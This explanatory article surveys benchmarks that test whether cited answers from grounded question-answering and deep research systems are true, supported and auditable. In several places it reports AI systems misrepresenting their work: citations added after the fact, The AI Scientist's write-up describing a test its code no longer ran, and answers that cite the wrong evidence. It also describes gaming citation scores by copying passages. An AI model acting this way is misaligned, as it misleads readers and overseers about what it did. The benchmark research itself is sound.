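# Benchmarks for grounded question answering: what they test about evidence, beyond answer accuracy

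## Answer accuracy, evidence support and process accountability

Grounded question answering means answering questions from identifiable sources, such as web pages or a company's files, instead of from a language model's memory alone. The system returns an answer, usually with citations, which are links or quotations that show where its statements come from. Examples include search engines with AI-written summaries, chatbots with web access, and "deep research" products that write long reports. Citations are meant to save the reader work. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system trained to attach a verbatim quotation to its answers, because a person can check a short quotation much faster than a whole web page.

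The simplest way to test a grounded question answering system is to compare its final answer with a reference answer. This measures answer accuracy but ignores the evidence, so a system can get every answer right while citing irrelevant pages. Benchmarks for grounded question answering are meant to measure what answer accuracy leaves out, though they differ considerably in which part they measure.

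### Four questions about one cited answer

Someone who wants to rely on a cited answer can ask four things about it.

1. Is the answer true?
2. Do the cited sources support it? That is, does the source, read on its own, establish the claim (one checkable statement in the answer)?
3. Did the system use those sources to produce the answer?
4. Can an outsider check the steps that led to it?

These are easy to run together, so here is a small case, adapted from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*:

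> Answer: George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out.
>
> Cited page: Harrison, born on 25 February 1943, released his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968.

If the system worked out the age from this page and kept a full record of doing so, the answer passes on all four counts. Now suppose the page gave his birth year incorrectly as 1941. A system that relied on it would answer 27. The page supports 27, the system used the page, and the record shows every step, but the answer is false.

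Or suppose the cited page gives his date of birth but doesn't mention the album. The system takes the birth date from the page, and the model fills in the release date from memory. The answer, 25, is still true, the page contributed to it, and the record may openly show where each date came from. But a reader who opens the page cannot derive the answer from it alone.

A model can also give a correct, supported answer without using the source it cites. It may have learned Harrison's age in training, written the sentence, and only then searched for a page to cite. The sentence is true, the page supports it, and a timestamped record would show an outsider that the search came after the sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital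 of Germany can cite a page that names Berlin, and the output looks the same whether or not the model drew on the page. Comparing the answer with the source therefore cannot establish citation faithfulness, which is whether the system relied on the source it cites.

Process accountability is the ability of an outsider to check what the system did at each step and what that step was based on. Even if the system made no mistakes, outsiders cannot check this when the operator publishes only the sentence and the link. They cannot find out which searches the system ran, or whether it found another page with a different date and ignored it.

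If an answer is true and the cited source supports it, whether the model used that source hardly matters for a simple fact such as a musician's age. Wallat and colleagues argue that it does matter in law and medicine, where complex documents make support difficult to check and a citation that misreports the origin of a statement invites unwarranted trust in the system. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, add a practical reason. They separate corroborative attribution, which finds a source that backs the output, from contributive attribution, which finds the training data that influenced it. Corroboration does little to explain why a model produced a statement, so when the statement is wrong, it does little to help the developer correct the model.

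### The "according to this source" test

Scoring support requires a definition of it. Rashkin and colleagues proposed one called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), and later work on citations has built on it. Suppose a system produces a statement *s* and points to *P*, a part of a larger collection (for example, a paragraph of Wikipedia). The statement is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

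The Harrison answer passes because AIS allows arithmetic and combining several passages. The page doesn't state his age, but readers can calculate it by subtracting one date from the other.

The test only works on a statement with a definite meaning, so AIS also requires that the statement be interpretable on its own. Rashkin and colleagues call such a statement a standalone proposition. "He was 25 years old" fails because "he" is unidentified, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't specify when. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is interpretable once the hearer knows the date of the statement, so the definition includes a time *t*.

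Real answers are full of pronouns and fragments, and a strict reading would throw most of them out. The definition therefore puts a paraphrase in place of each sentence. Asked how old Harrison was when the album came out, a system may return just "25 years old"; in that context the fragment means the full sentence about Harrison and the album, and the hearer judges the full sentence. Linguists call such a paraphrase an explicature. Writing *c* for the context (the conversation so far plus the time) and *E(c, s)* for the explicature, the full definition has four conditions:

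1. The system provides *P* along with *s*.
2. *s* has a clear meaning in *c*, so that *E(c, s)* exists.
3. *E(c, s)* is a standalone proposition, which rules out questions.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *E(c, s)*" at time *t*.

A sentence about "the band", in a conversation that leaves unclear which band, fails the second condition whatever the source contains.

Rashkin and colleagues turned this into a two-stage task for human raters. Raters first read the output without the source and judged whether they could interpret all of it. They saw the source only if they could, and then judged whether it fully supported all of the information in the output. Hiding the source at first was crucial to keeping the ratings strict, because people tend to forgive a vague sentence when the missing context is in front of them. A single unsupported detail failed the whole output, as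 did wording that misled or left out important context.

The test still leaves room for judgement. For example, a rater might have to judge the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes against a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is correct, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues point out that such background knowledge varies from person to person, and they told raters to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text. Each benchmark has to decide how much background knowledge the "generic hearer" has, and different decisions will give different scores for the same answer.

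### Why support does not imply truth

Someone can affirm "according to this page, Harrison was 27" without claiming that he was 27. Rashkin and colleagues intended AIS to work this way. It does not measure factuality, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

Menick and colleagues found with GopherCite that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Raters marked two false answers as supported by the passages the system quoted. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

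Careless rating may explain this, and better instructions would probably catch some of it, but Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem in the format itself, which encourages such answers. If the search finds no document denying that Red Bull makes wings grow, a system that must quote something can find a quotation only for the false answer. They also warn of cherry-picking. A study may fully support a claim while several failed replications go uncited, and a test that compares one claim with one source cannot detect the omission.

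Outsiders can exploit this gap. Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted on his own blog an invented article about a hot-dog championship in South Dakota and the technology reporters who excel at such contests. Within about a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search features were presenting the contents as fact, with his post as the source. Those answers would pass the "according to" test. Such errors can also arise without a deliberate experiment. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes how a feedback loop between a search engine's AI and a real company's fictional website led him to think he had missed something major in his own reporting.

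### Entailment models and LLM judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use software to test whether a source supports a claim. An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, here whether a source passage implies a claim. Wallat and colleagues describe it as a common tool for checking citations. Its input is only those two texts, so even a correct prediction about support does not show whether the passage is true.

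An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade another system's output. It can apply a rubric with several criteria, whereas an entailment model gives one verdict. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account of Claude's research feature, describes a judge that scored factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and tool-use efficiency in a single call.

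Either kind of checker can be wrong, so Worledge and colleagues recommend testing an evaluator against others. Anthropic's experience also suggests keeping people involved. Its human testers noticed that early agents preferred content farms, written to rank high in search results, over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. A check of citation accuracy can miss this problem because an answer can cite a content farm accurately.

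Benchmarks combine verdicts on individual claims and citations into two common scores. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their cited sources, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they are attached to.

### From one retrieval to a chain of summaries

Researchers first developed these tests for systems that mostly answered in one pass. In standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software fetches the passages most similar to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Since only one writing step separates the source from the answer, a checker needs only a sentence and its source passage to judge whether the passage supports the sentence.

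A deep research agent plans, searches and reads over many steps before it writes. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal version with three tools: web search, which returns titles, URLs and snippets; web fetch, which returns the content of a page; and stop. Given an objective *q*, the agent searches and fetches repeatedly to collect evidence *D*, then generates a report *r = f(q, D)* from the objective and the evidence. The results of one search shape the next query, so an early misreading can affect all the later steps.

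Many systems also divide the work among several models. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. An orchestrator plans and assigns tasks, and several readers extract snippets from documents in parallel. An aggregator then condenses each task's snippets into a "mini-report". When the orchestrator has enough mini-reports or runs out of budget, a writer produces the final text with citations.

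In this process, a fact moves from a web page to a snippet, then to a mini-report, and then to a sentence in the final report. At each of these three steps, a language model rewrites text that another model selected, and it may drop a qualification or merge two sources that disagree. The final report cites the web page, although the writer may have worked from a summary of extracts, so the citation doesn't show the reader these rewritings.

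Anthropic's system is structured similarly, with a lead agent and subagents that search separately and condense what they find. Its guidelines assign two to four subagents with 10 to 15 tool calls each (20 to 60 in total) to a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents to complex research. Once the research is complete, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents to find specific places for the citations. The subagents gathered those documents and the report presumably rests on them, so the citations aren't necessarily post-rationalized. But another model decides afterwards which page to cite for a given sentence, so the citations don't record what the writer relied on.

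Errors in the middle of such a chain can be invisible in the final text. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee et al., 2026) discusses a case from The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The system planned a cross-validation test at several settings. Later revisions of the code in effect tested only one, but the write-up still described the broader test. Having a second model review the draft may not help much, because reviewer agents often work from the same evidence as the writer. They can confirm that the text is internally consistent and still miss the earlier error.

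### What a run log can and cannot show

Finding an error like that requires checking the run log, which is the record of an agent's searches, page reads, tool calls and intermediate text. In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also include memory operations and messages between agents. Documentation of how a company trained and deployed a model is a separate record that does not cover tool calls, retries or delegation to sub-agents (*Auditable Agents*, 2026).

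Process accountability requires a log, but a log alone is not enough. Rasheed and colleagues observe that agent logs typically hold the queries, the retrieved papers and the executed code, with no link from each claim to its evidence. An auditor would have to reconstruct those links. Wang and colleagues add that influence on an agent's actions is different from support for its claims, since a false item in memory can cause an action while supporting nothing, and two quite different runs can end in the same set of supported claims. One agent might find the right page at once, and another only after discarding several that contradicted it.

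Some entries also deserve more weight than others. The software that runs the agent can record directly that the agent fetched a page, but someone has to judge afterwards whether the page supports a claim. A citation written by the agent is a self-report, which Wang and colleagues class as the weakest kind of link. They are equally cautious about the model's written reasoning, because it is text the model produced and not an observation of the computation behind the answer.

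Zhao et al. (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, point out that an agent's own log may be the only record of its actions, and that the agent being controlled often records its own approvals. In their method, a claim about an agent must name the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the claim stays undecidable if required evidence is missing. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which they cite, requires less than this. High-risk systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of protection against later tampering in the systems they reviewed, so an outsider who receives a log mostly has to trust whoever provides it.

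## Datasets with the evidence marked in advance: HotpotQA, BrowseComp-Plus and CiteVQA

Before anyone tests a system, the makers of a dataset can mark the passages that answer each question, called the gold evidence. A program then compares the gold evidence with the passages a system cites, much as it compares the system's answer with a reference answer. This way of scoring evidence requires neither a run log nor a judge. People judge support once, while building the dataset, and every later test reuses their judgement.

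### HotpotQA and the joint score

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions about Wikipedia that crowd workers wrote. A worker saw the opening paragraphs of two related articles, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. Yang and colleagues call these sentences supporting facts. Researchers call such questions multi-hop because the reader has to combine information from more than one place.

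In the easier of two test settings, the system receives the two original paragraphs mixed with eight distracting ones. In the harder setting, it must search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Either way, it returns an answer and a list of supporting sentences.

In one example, the system must name the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*. The answer is Malfunkshun. The two paragraphs have eight sentences in total, and the gold evidence is sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun (band)" and cites sentences 1, 2, 7 and 8.

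Three of its four citations are in the gold evidence, so evidence precision is 3/4. It found three of the five marked sentences, so evidence recall is 3/5. Evidence F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The answer gets the same treatment word by word. One of its two words is in the reference answer, which gives a precision of 1/2, and the reference answer's only word is there, which gives a recall of 1. For the joint score, the program multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls, and then computes F1 from the products:

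| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Evidence | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Joint | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The joint F1 is lower than either the answer F1 or the evidence F1 because it counts errors in both. A system that gave a perfect answer but identified none of the marked sentences would have a joint F1 of zero.

Two other datasets have all-or-nothing versions of this rule. FEVER (2018), a fact-checking dataset, gives credit for correctly judging a claim supported or refuted only if the system also returns a complete set of marked evidence. KILT (2020), which bases question answering, fact-checking and other tasks on a single copy of Wikipedia, has scores that count an answer only if the system ranks the right pages at the top.

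The Malfunkshun case also shows that the evidence marks can be debatable. The system lost recall for leaving out sentence 4, even though the question can be answered without it. That sentence says only that Mother Love Bone was an American rock band formed in Seattle in 1987.

### Naming the facts without connecting them

Yang and colleagues presented supporting facts as a way to test whether a system can explain its answers. Some questions, such as "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", can be answered from one article alone, in this case Iron Maiden's. Because of such shortcuts, they also had workers write yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

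Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, described a shortcut they call disconnected reasoning, which works even when a system has to name its evidence. Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. A sound method is to find the sentence that dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, then look for a country that became independent that year. But a system can also pick the only sentence that mentions the Cold War and, separately, the only sentence that dates a country's independence. It then names both supporting facts and answers "India" without comparing the two years.

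To measure it, they split a question's supporting facts into two groups and ran the model twice, each time with one group removed from the text. Then they combined the two outputs mechanically. For the evidence they took every fact the model had named in either run, and for the answer they took whichever one the model was more confident in. If the combined output is correct, the model can earn its credit without ever seeing all the facts together. (With *n* supporting facts there are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1 ways to split them, and success on any one of them counts.)

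XLNet, a large language model of the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. By this measure, only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts, about the same as for a much simpler neural network. However, the probe only measures what a model can score without connecting facts. The model may still connect them when it sees the full text, but ordinary HotpotQA scores can't show whether it does.

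Trivedi and colleagues also proposed a fix, which adds copies of each question with some of the supporting facts removed. A model gets credit for a question only if it recognises that these copies lack sufficient evidence. If the Cold War sentence were removed, a model using disconnected reasoning would pick a sentence about another war that started in 1950 and still treat the evidence as sufficient. Training on the altered dataset cut the answer F1 that models could reach through disconnected reasoning by 19 points.

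The same group later built MuSiQue (2022), which chains single-step questions so that each step needs the answer to the previous one. According to *Locate Then Ask* (2022), 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) has questions of two to four hops, annotated with the reasoning path as well as the supporting facts.

### BrowseComp-Plus: a fixed web for search agents

Deep research agents usually search the live web, where nobody can mark all the evidence in advance. OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts, has short reference answers but no list of pages that support them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds the evidence for 830 of these questions, along with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents for agents to search.

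Chen and colleagues first gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer, and had it look for pages that support each clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking what it found. They had to highlight the text that justified each clue and confirm that the clues together were enough to answer the question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. To make the agents' task harder, Chen and colleagues added about 76 pages per question that Google returned for parts of the question.

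In BrowseComp-Plus, a question has 6.1 evidence documents on average, of which 2.9 contain the answer, sometimes only implicitly. For example, if a question asks how many publications an author has, the author's publication list counts as containing the answer even if the number doesn't appear on the page.

Chen and colleagues measured how many of the evidence documents an agent's searches returned at any point in the run. They also computed precision and recall for the documents cited in the final answer by matching them against the marked documents. They didn't check whether each cited document supports the claim it is attached to, so these scores aren't comparable with claim-by-claim citation precision and recall. The figures below are percentages for 2025 models, all using the same search tool.

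| Agent | Answer accuracy | Evidence found | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 62.3 |
| o3 | 63.5 | 73.2 | 91.8 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 58.5 | 28.2 |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 look the same on answer accuracy, but Opus found considerably more of the evidence and cited more of it, which gave readers more to check the answer against.

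The marked documents also help show why a model failed. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents, its accuracy rose to 93.5%, so its main difficulty had been finding the evidence. Annotators checked the remaining errors and confirmed that the documents contained what was needed. The search tool matters too. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 55.9% when it used BM25, an older method that matches keywords.

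Some of these scores need careful interpretation. To save money, Chen and colleagues showed the agents only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each document, while the documents average more than 5,000 words. An agent could therefore get credit for citing a document whose relevant passage it never saw. Also, o3 had the highest citation precision of the models tested, but it had also proposed the candidate evidence pages. That may have helped it, since a model will tend to cite the kind of page it would have suggested.

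The scoring treats every unmarked document as irrelevant, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some may be useful. To investigate, they enlarged the collection to 9.8 million documents. The best search tool then ranked fewer of the marked documents among its top five results (11.6% instead of 14.5%), because new pages had taken their places. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%. Accuracy should have held up if many of the new pages had contained good evidence, so they seem mostly to have made answering harder, at least for this weak agent.

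*CORE* (2026) tests agents on the original BrowseComp-Plus and on a variant with a much larger collection, about 553 million documents that others had assembled independently of the benchmark. A question stays in the variant only if automatic verification, an independent agent and human reviewers all find that the new collection supports every reasoning step.

### From whole documents to passages

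A citation to the right document may still leave the reader with thousands of words to search. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) told two small open models to name a source document after every claim and quote the supporting text, then scored the documents and quotations separately. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, had an F1 of 58 for choosing the marked documents and 6 for quoting the marked passages.

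The passage score is low partly because models don't always copy text exactly. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, Qwen3-8B's passage score rose from 13 to 62 when software replaced near-verbatim quotations with the closest text in the document. But with the other model, Gemma-3-12B, the same replacement lowered the BioASQ passage score from 29 to 21.

Yeginbergen and colleagues also read through the documents marked as gold evidence in ASQA and in ExpertQA, a set of questions from 32 fields, and found that many give only general background, with no statement that supports the answer. They discarded about 850 examples for this reason. Document-level scoring would have given a system full credit for citing those documents.

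*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by having professional annotators read every passage. The benchmark, from Amazon, has 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages, taken from the web and from private-style collections such as the emails of the energy company Enron. Annotators labelled each passage as answering the question, giving related information, being outdated, and so on. They then wrote a long answer with citations, using only the relevant passages. The vendor quoted $9.65 per question, or about $23,000 for the whole set. Once the passages are labelled, scoring a model's citations only requires comparing them with the list of relevant passages.

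The model gets the same passages and writes its own cited answer. Its attribution F1 measures how well its citations agree with those in the human answer, and no model scored above 58.9%. (These were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

The figure is hard to interpret because the human answers leave out many relevant passages. Each question has about 15 passages, and on broad web topics the annotators found 86% of them relevant, yet the human answers cite only five sources on average. A model loses precision when it cites a relevant passage that the human answer doesn't cite, even if the passage supports its claim. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, had a recall of 76% and a precision of 48%. Sorodoc and colleagues suspect that smaller models cite too much. That may be right, but the low precision could also come from good citations that the human writers didn't use.

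The passage labels are more informative in another of their scores, which counts an answer only if it addresses the question and the relevant passages support every factual sentence in it. An LLM judges whether the passages support each sentence. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 70.5% when any supplied passage could count as support, and 59.4% when only relevant ones could. The difference comes from answers that accurately repeat outdated or irrelevant material, which would pass a check that only compared claims with their sources.

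The annotators judged that the passages didn't contain enough information to answer 427 of the questions, so the right response to these is to decline. GPT-4o did this most often, in 31.1% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 25.3%. No model wrongly declined more than 3.3% of the answerable questions. As with the altered HotpotQA questions, the dataset's makers know what is missing, so they can test whether a system detects it. A score based only on citations gives no credit for a correct refusal, because a refusal has nothing to cite.

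### CiteVQA: the right answer from the wrong table

Much of the information in contracts, financial reports and scientific papers is in tables and figures. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which average 41 pages. A model must answer each question and give the page and coordinates of a box around each piece of evidence. Each piece must be a complete unit, such as a paragraph, table or figure.

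One question asks for the hourly rates of a technical lead and a programmer in each of a contract's five possible one-year extensions. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, beginning with $170 for the technical lead. But it drew its box around a different price table, where the corresponding rate is $145. A reader who followed the citation would conclude that the answer was wrong.

AI models produced the gold evidence here. An AI agent first collected related pieces of a document, and a model wrote a question and answer from them. The software then hid one piece at a time and had a strong model answer from the rest. If the model failed, the hidden piece counted as crucial evidence. Ma and colleagues dropped any question without at least one crucial piece. Experts who reviewed a sample of 200 rated the evidence quality 4.91 out of 5.

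Hiding a piece of evidence shows that the model needs it when given only the rest of the package, but the document may still contain other evidence for the answer. If a summary table 20 pages later repeats the same rates but isn't in the package, a citation to that table won't match any of the marked evidence.

To decide whether a predicted box matches a marked one, the program divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover together. A result of at least 0.5 is a match. Recall is the share of crucial pieces that the model's boxes match. The main score, Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA), is 1 or 0 for each question:

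> SAA = 1 if Ans ≥ 4 and (Rel ≥ 4 or Recall ≥ 0.6); otherwise SAA = 0

An LLM judge grades the correctness of the answer (Ans) and how well the cited regions support it (Rel), each from 0 to 5. The "or" allows for valid evidence that nobody marked, since the judge can still accept boxes that miss the crucial pieces. This probably makes a large difference, as GPT-5.4 passed on 59% of the questions even though its boxes matched only 31% of the crucial evidence.

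Ma and colleagues tested 20 models. Three of them had almost the same average answer grade, rescaled to 100, and very different SAA scores:

| Model | Answer grade | SAA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

No open model had an SAA above 22.5. Ma and colleagues call this pattern of right answers with wrong regions "attribution hallucination". They concluded that the models were citing the wrong evidence, not just drawing sloppy boxes. Citations of the wrong page or the wrong element made up 35% to 52% of failures, while badly fitted boxes around a crucial piece of evidence made up only 1% to 5%.

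### Coordinates, quotations and unmarked evidence

Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, disagree about the open models. They suspected that these models can often identify the evidence but can't express its position as numbers. To test this, they kept the models, pages and questions the same and changed only the form of the citation. The model quoted its evidence, and separate software found the region the quotation came from.

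When six open models cited evidence by coordinates, their recall was at most 8.1%. Recall rose to 25.9–46.9% when they quoted the evidence instead, and the share of correct answers that lacked adequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%.

Much of the apparent failure to find evidence therefore came from models writing the wrong coordinates. Ma and colleagues couldn't have seen this in their breakdown of failures, because it counts a box in the wrong part of the right page as a wrong element, whether the model misidentified the evidence or only misplaced the box. Their concern still holds, though, since even with quotations the best of the six models failed to back 39% of its correct answers.

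For copyright reasons, Ma and colleagues distribute links to the PDFs instead of the files, which makes the test harder to repeat. Within about two months of the benchmark's publication, Liu and colleagues could verify only 719 of the 987 single-document questions, because some PDFs had disappeared or changed. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed collection of documents.

Liu and colleagues also trained one of the models to quote better evidence, after which it cited 4.6 regions per answer instead of 2.1. Its precision dropped from 37.6% to 26.5%, since the scoring counts any citation outside the marked regions as wrong. But a separate judge model scored the relevance of the cited regions themselves, and on the questions where the trained model cited more than before, that score rose from 52.3 to 60.1. Many of the extra citations apparently pointed to good evidence that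 hadn't been marked. This interpretation depends on the judge's scores being reliable, but the result is fairly direct evidence that precision against marked passages can fall while the citations improve.

In another test, Liu and colleagues ignored the model's quotations and searched the document using only the question and the model's finished answer. For three of the six models, this search found more of the marked regions than the quotations did. With Gemma-3-12B, recall was 41.8% for the search and 29.9% for the quotations. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers contain clues to where the evidence is. The search had no access to the model's reasoning, so a match with gold evidence may not show how a model reached its answer.

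## Support judged by a model: ALCE and FACTS Grounding

When a benchmark only accepts evidence that someone marked in advance, a system can lose credit for citing a good passage that nobody marked. The alternative is to have a model judge whether the sources support the system's answer. Any passage that supports the claim can then earn credit. But the scores are only as good as the judge, and a developer who tunes a system to raise its score may end up exploiting the judge's mistakes.

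### ALCE's questions and passages

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). Earlier tests of cited answers had mostly relied on commercial search engines and human raters, which made them expensive and hard to repeat. ALCE has fixed collections of text and does all its scoring with software. It takes 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets:

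- **ASQA** has ambiguous factual questions. "When did the US break away from England?" could refer to the declaration of independence in 1776 or the peace treaty in 1783, and a good answer covers both. The system searches 21 million passages from Wikipedia.
- **QAMPARI** has questions whose answer is a list, such as the films in which Gong Li appeared. There are 13 correct items on average, and the system searches the same Wikipedia passages.
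- **ELI5** has how, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The system searches 899 million passages from the web.

In ALCE, the system finds 100-word passages, writes an answer, and attaches up to three citations to each sentence. ALCE treats each sentence as one claim, or each list item in QAMPARI. This includes sentences that need no source, such as "I'm happy to help", because Gao and colleagues found that almost every sentence in their models' answers needed a source.

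### How ALCE scores a citation

To judge support, ALCE uses TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Write φ(text, *s*) = 1 if TRUE predicts that the text implies the sentence *s*, and 0 if not. For a sentence *s* that cites a set of passages *C*:

> Recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

An answer's citation recall is the average of its sentences' recall scores. The metric automates the "according to this source" test by using the entailment model in place of the generic hearer.

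Citation precision concerns each citation separately. A passage *c* is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other passages suffice without it:

> *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1
>
> Precision(*c*) = 1 if Recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

The citation precision of an answer is the average over its citations.

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "George Harrison, born in 1943, released *Wonderwall Music* in 1968", citing passage A for his date of birth and passage B for the album's release date. Together the passages support the sentence, so recall is 1. Removing either one would leave the sentence without full support, so both count as precise. If the sentence also cited a passage about the history of Liverpool, that passage would count as irrelevant, and precision would be 2/3.

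If two passages each gave both dates, both would count as precise, even though one would be enough. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow this because writers often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

ALCE counts a citation as precise only if the sentence's citations together support the sentence. This recall requirement is needed because of the second condition for irrelevance. Suppose the sentence cites only the Liverpool passage. Removing that passage leaves no citations to support the sentence, so the passage doesn't meet the definition of irrelevant. Without the recall requirement, ALCE would count this useless citation as precise, along with any group of citations that together failed to support their sentence.

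The requirement also makes the precision score harsh when the citations support only part of a sentence. If the Harrison sentence also named the record label, and neither A nor B mentioned it, recall would be 0 and both citations would score 0 for precision, the same as two irrelevant passages about Liverpool. This helps explain why ALCE's recall and precision scores are often close together.

Partial support causes another problem when two passages support the same part of a sentence. Suppose the answer cites A, B and a third passage, A2, from another biography that also gives Harrison's date of birth. A counts as irrelevant because B and A2 suffice without it, and A2 counts as irrelevant because A and B suffice. Only B counts as relevant, so precision falls to 1/3. But each passage supports part of the sentence, and deleting both A and A2 would leave the date of birth without a source.

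Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalises such citations. Nelson Liu and others avoided the problem in a 2023 evaluation of search engines by having people choose between full, partial and no support. But no existing model could make that distinction, and ChatGPT did poorly when Gao and colleagues tried it. Human annotators agreed with only 66% of ALCE's judgements that a citation was irrelevant.

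### Copying the source

A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying a passage and citing it, since any text implies itself. For this reason, ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. It measures fluency with MAUVE, which statistically compares a system's answers with human-written ones. Correctness on ASQA is the share of reference short answers that appear word for word in the response. ELI5 has no short answers, so a language model drew three claims from each reference answer, and TRUE checks how many of them the response implies.

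Gao and colleagues tried two versions of the shortcut on ASQA:

| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| Top search result, copied whole | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences of the top result | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 |

The two copied sentences read well but leave out most of the answer. Copying the whole passage is harder to detect, because its correctness score is only about five points below ChatGPT's and higher than the 31.9 scored by Vicuna-13B, an open model. Only its fluency score is clearly low, mainly because the passage is longer than typical human answers, which average 65 words.

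MAUVE is a weak defence against copied passages because it is sensitive to length, and Gao and colleagues use it mainly as a sanity check. A system that copied a shorter, better chosen extract might well go undetected. On ELI5 the correctness score works better, with 3.0 for the copied passage and 12.0 for ChatGPT. ALCE has no combined score like HotpotQA's joint F1, so a leaderboard that showed only the citation scores would put the copied passages at the top.

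### Results from 2023

The models below are long out of date, but the differences between methods are still informative. Each of the first three systems received the top five passages for the question. The last answered without any passages, and software then attached the most similar passage to each sentence.

| System | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall |
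|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40.4 | 73.6 | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers | 40.2 | 84.8 | 11.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.3 | 68.5 | 14.2 | 44.0 |
| ChatGPT from memory, citations added later | 38.3 | 26.7 | 18.6 | 15.5 |

On ELI5, the cited passages did not fully support about half of the sentences ChatGPT wrote after reading retrieved passages, and slightly more than half of GPT-4's. ChatGPT answering from memory had the highest correctness of the four but by far the lowest citation recall. Irrelevant passages had distracted the models that read before writing, while the answers from memory were often right but did not closely resemble any retrieved passage.

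The software chose passages by similarity alone, and a better search could have raised recall, so the low recall doesn't mean that the metric detects post-rationalization.

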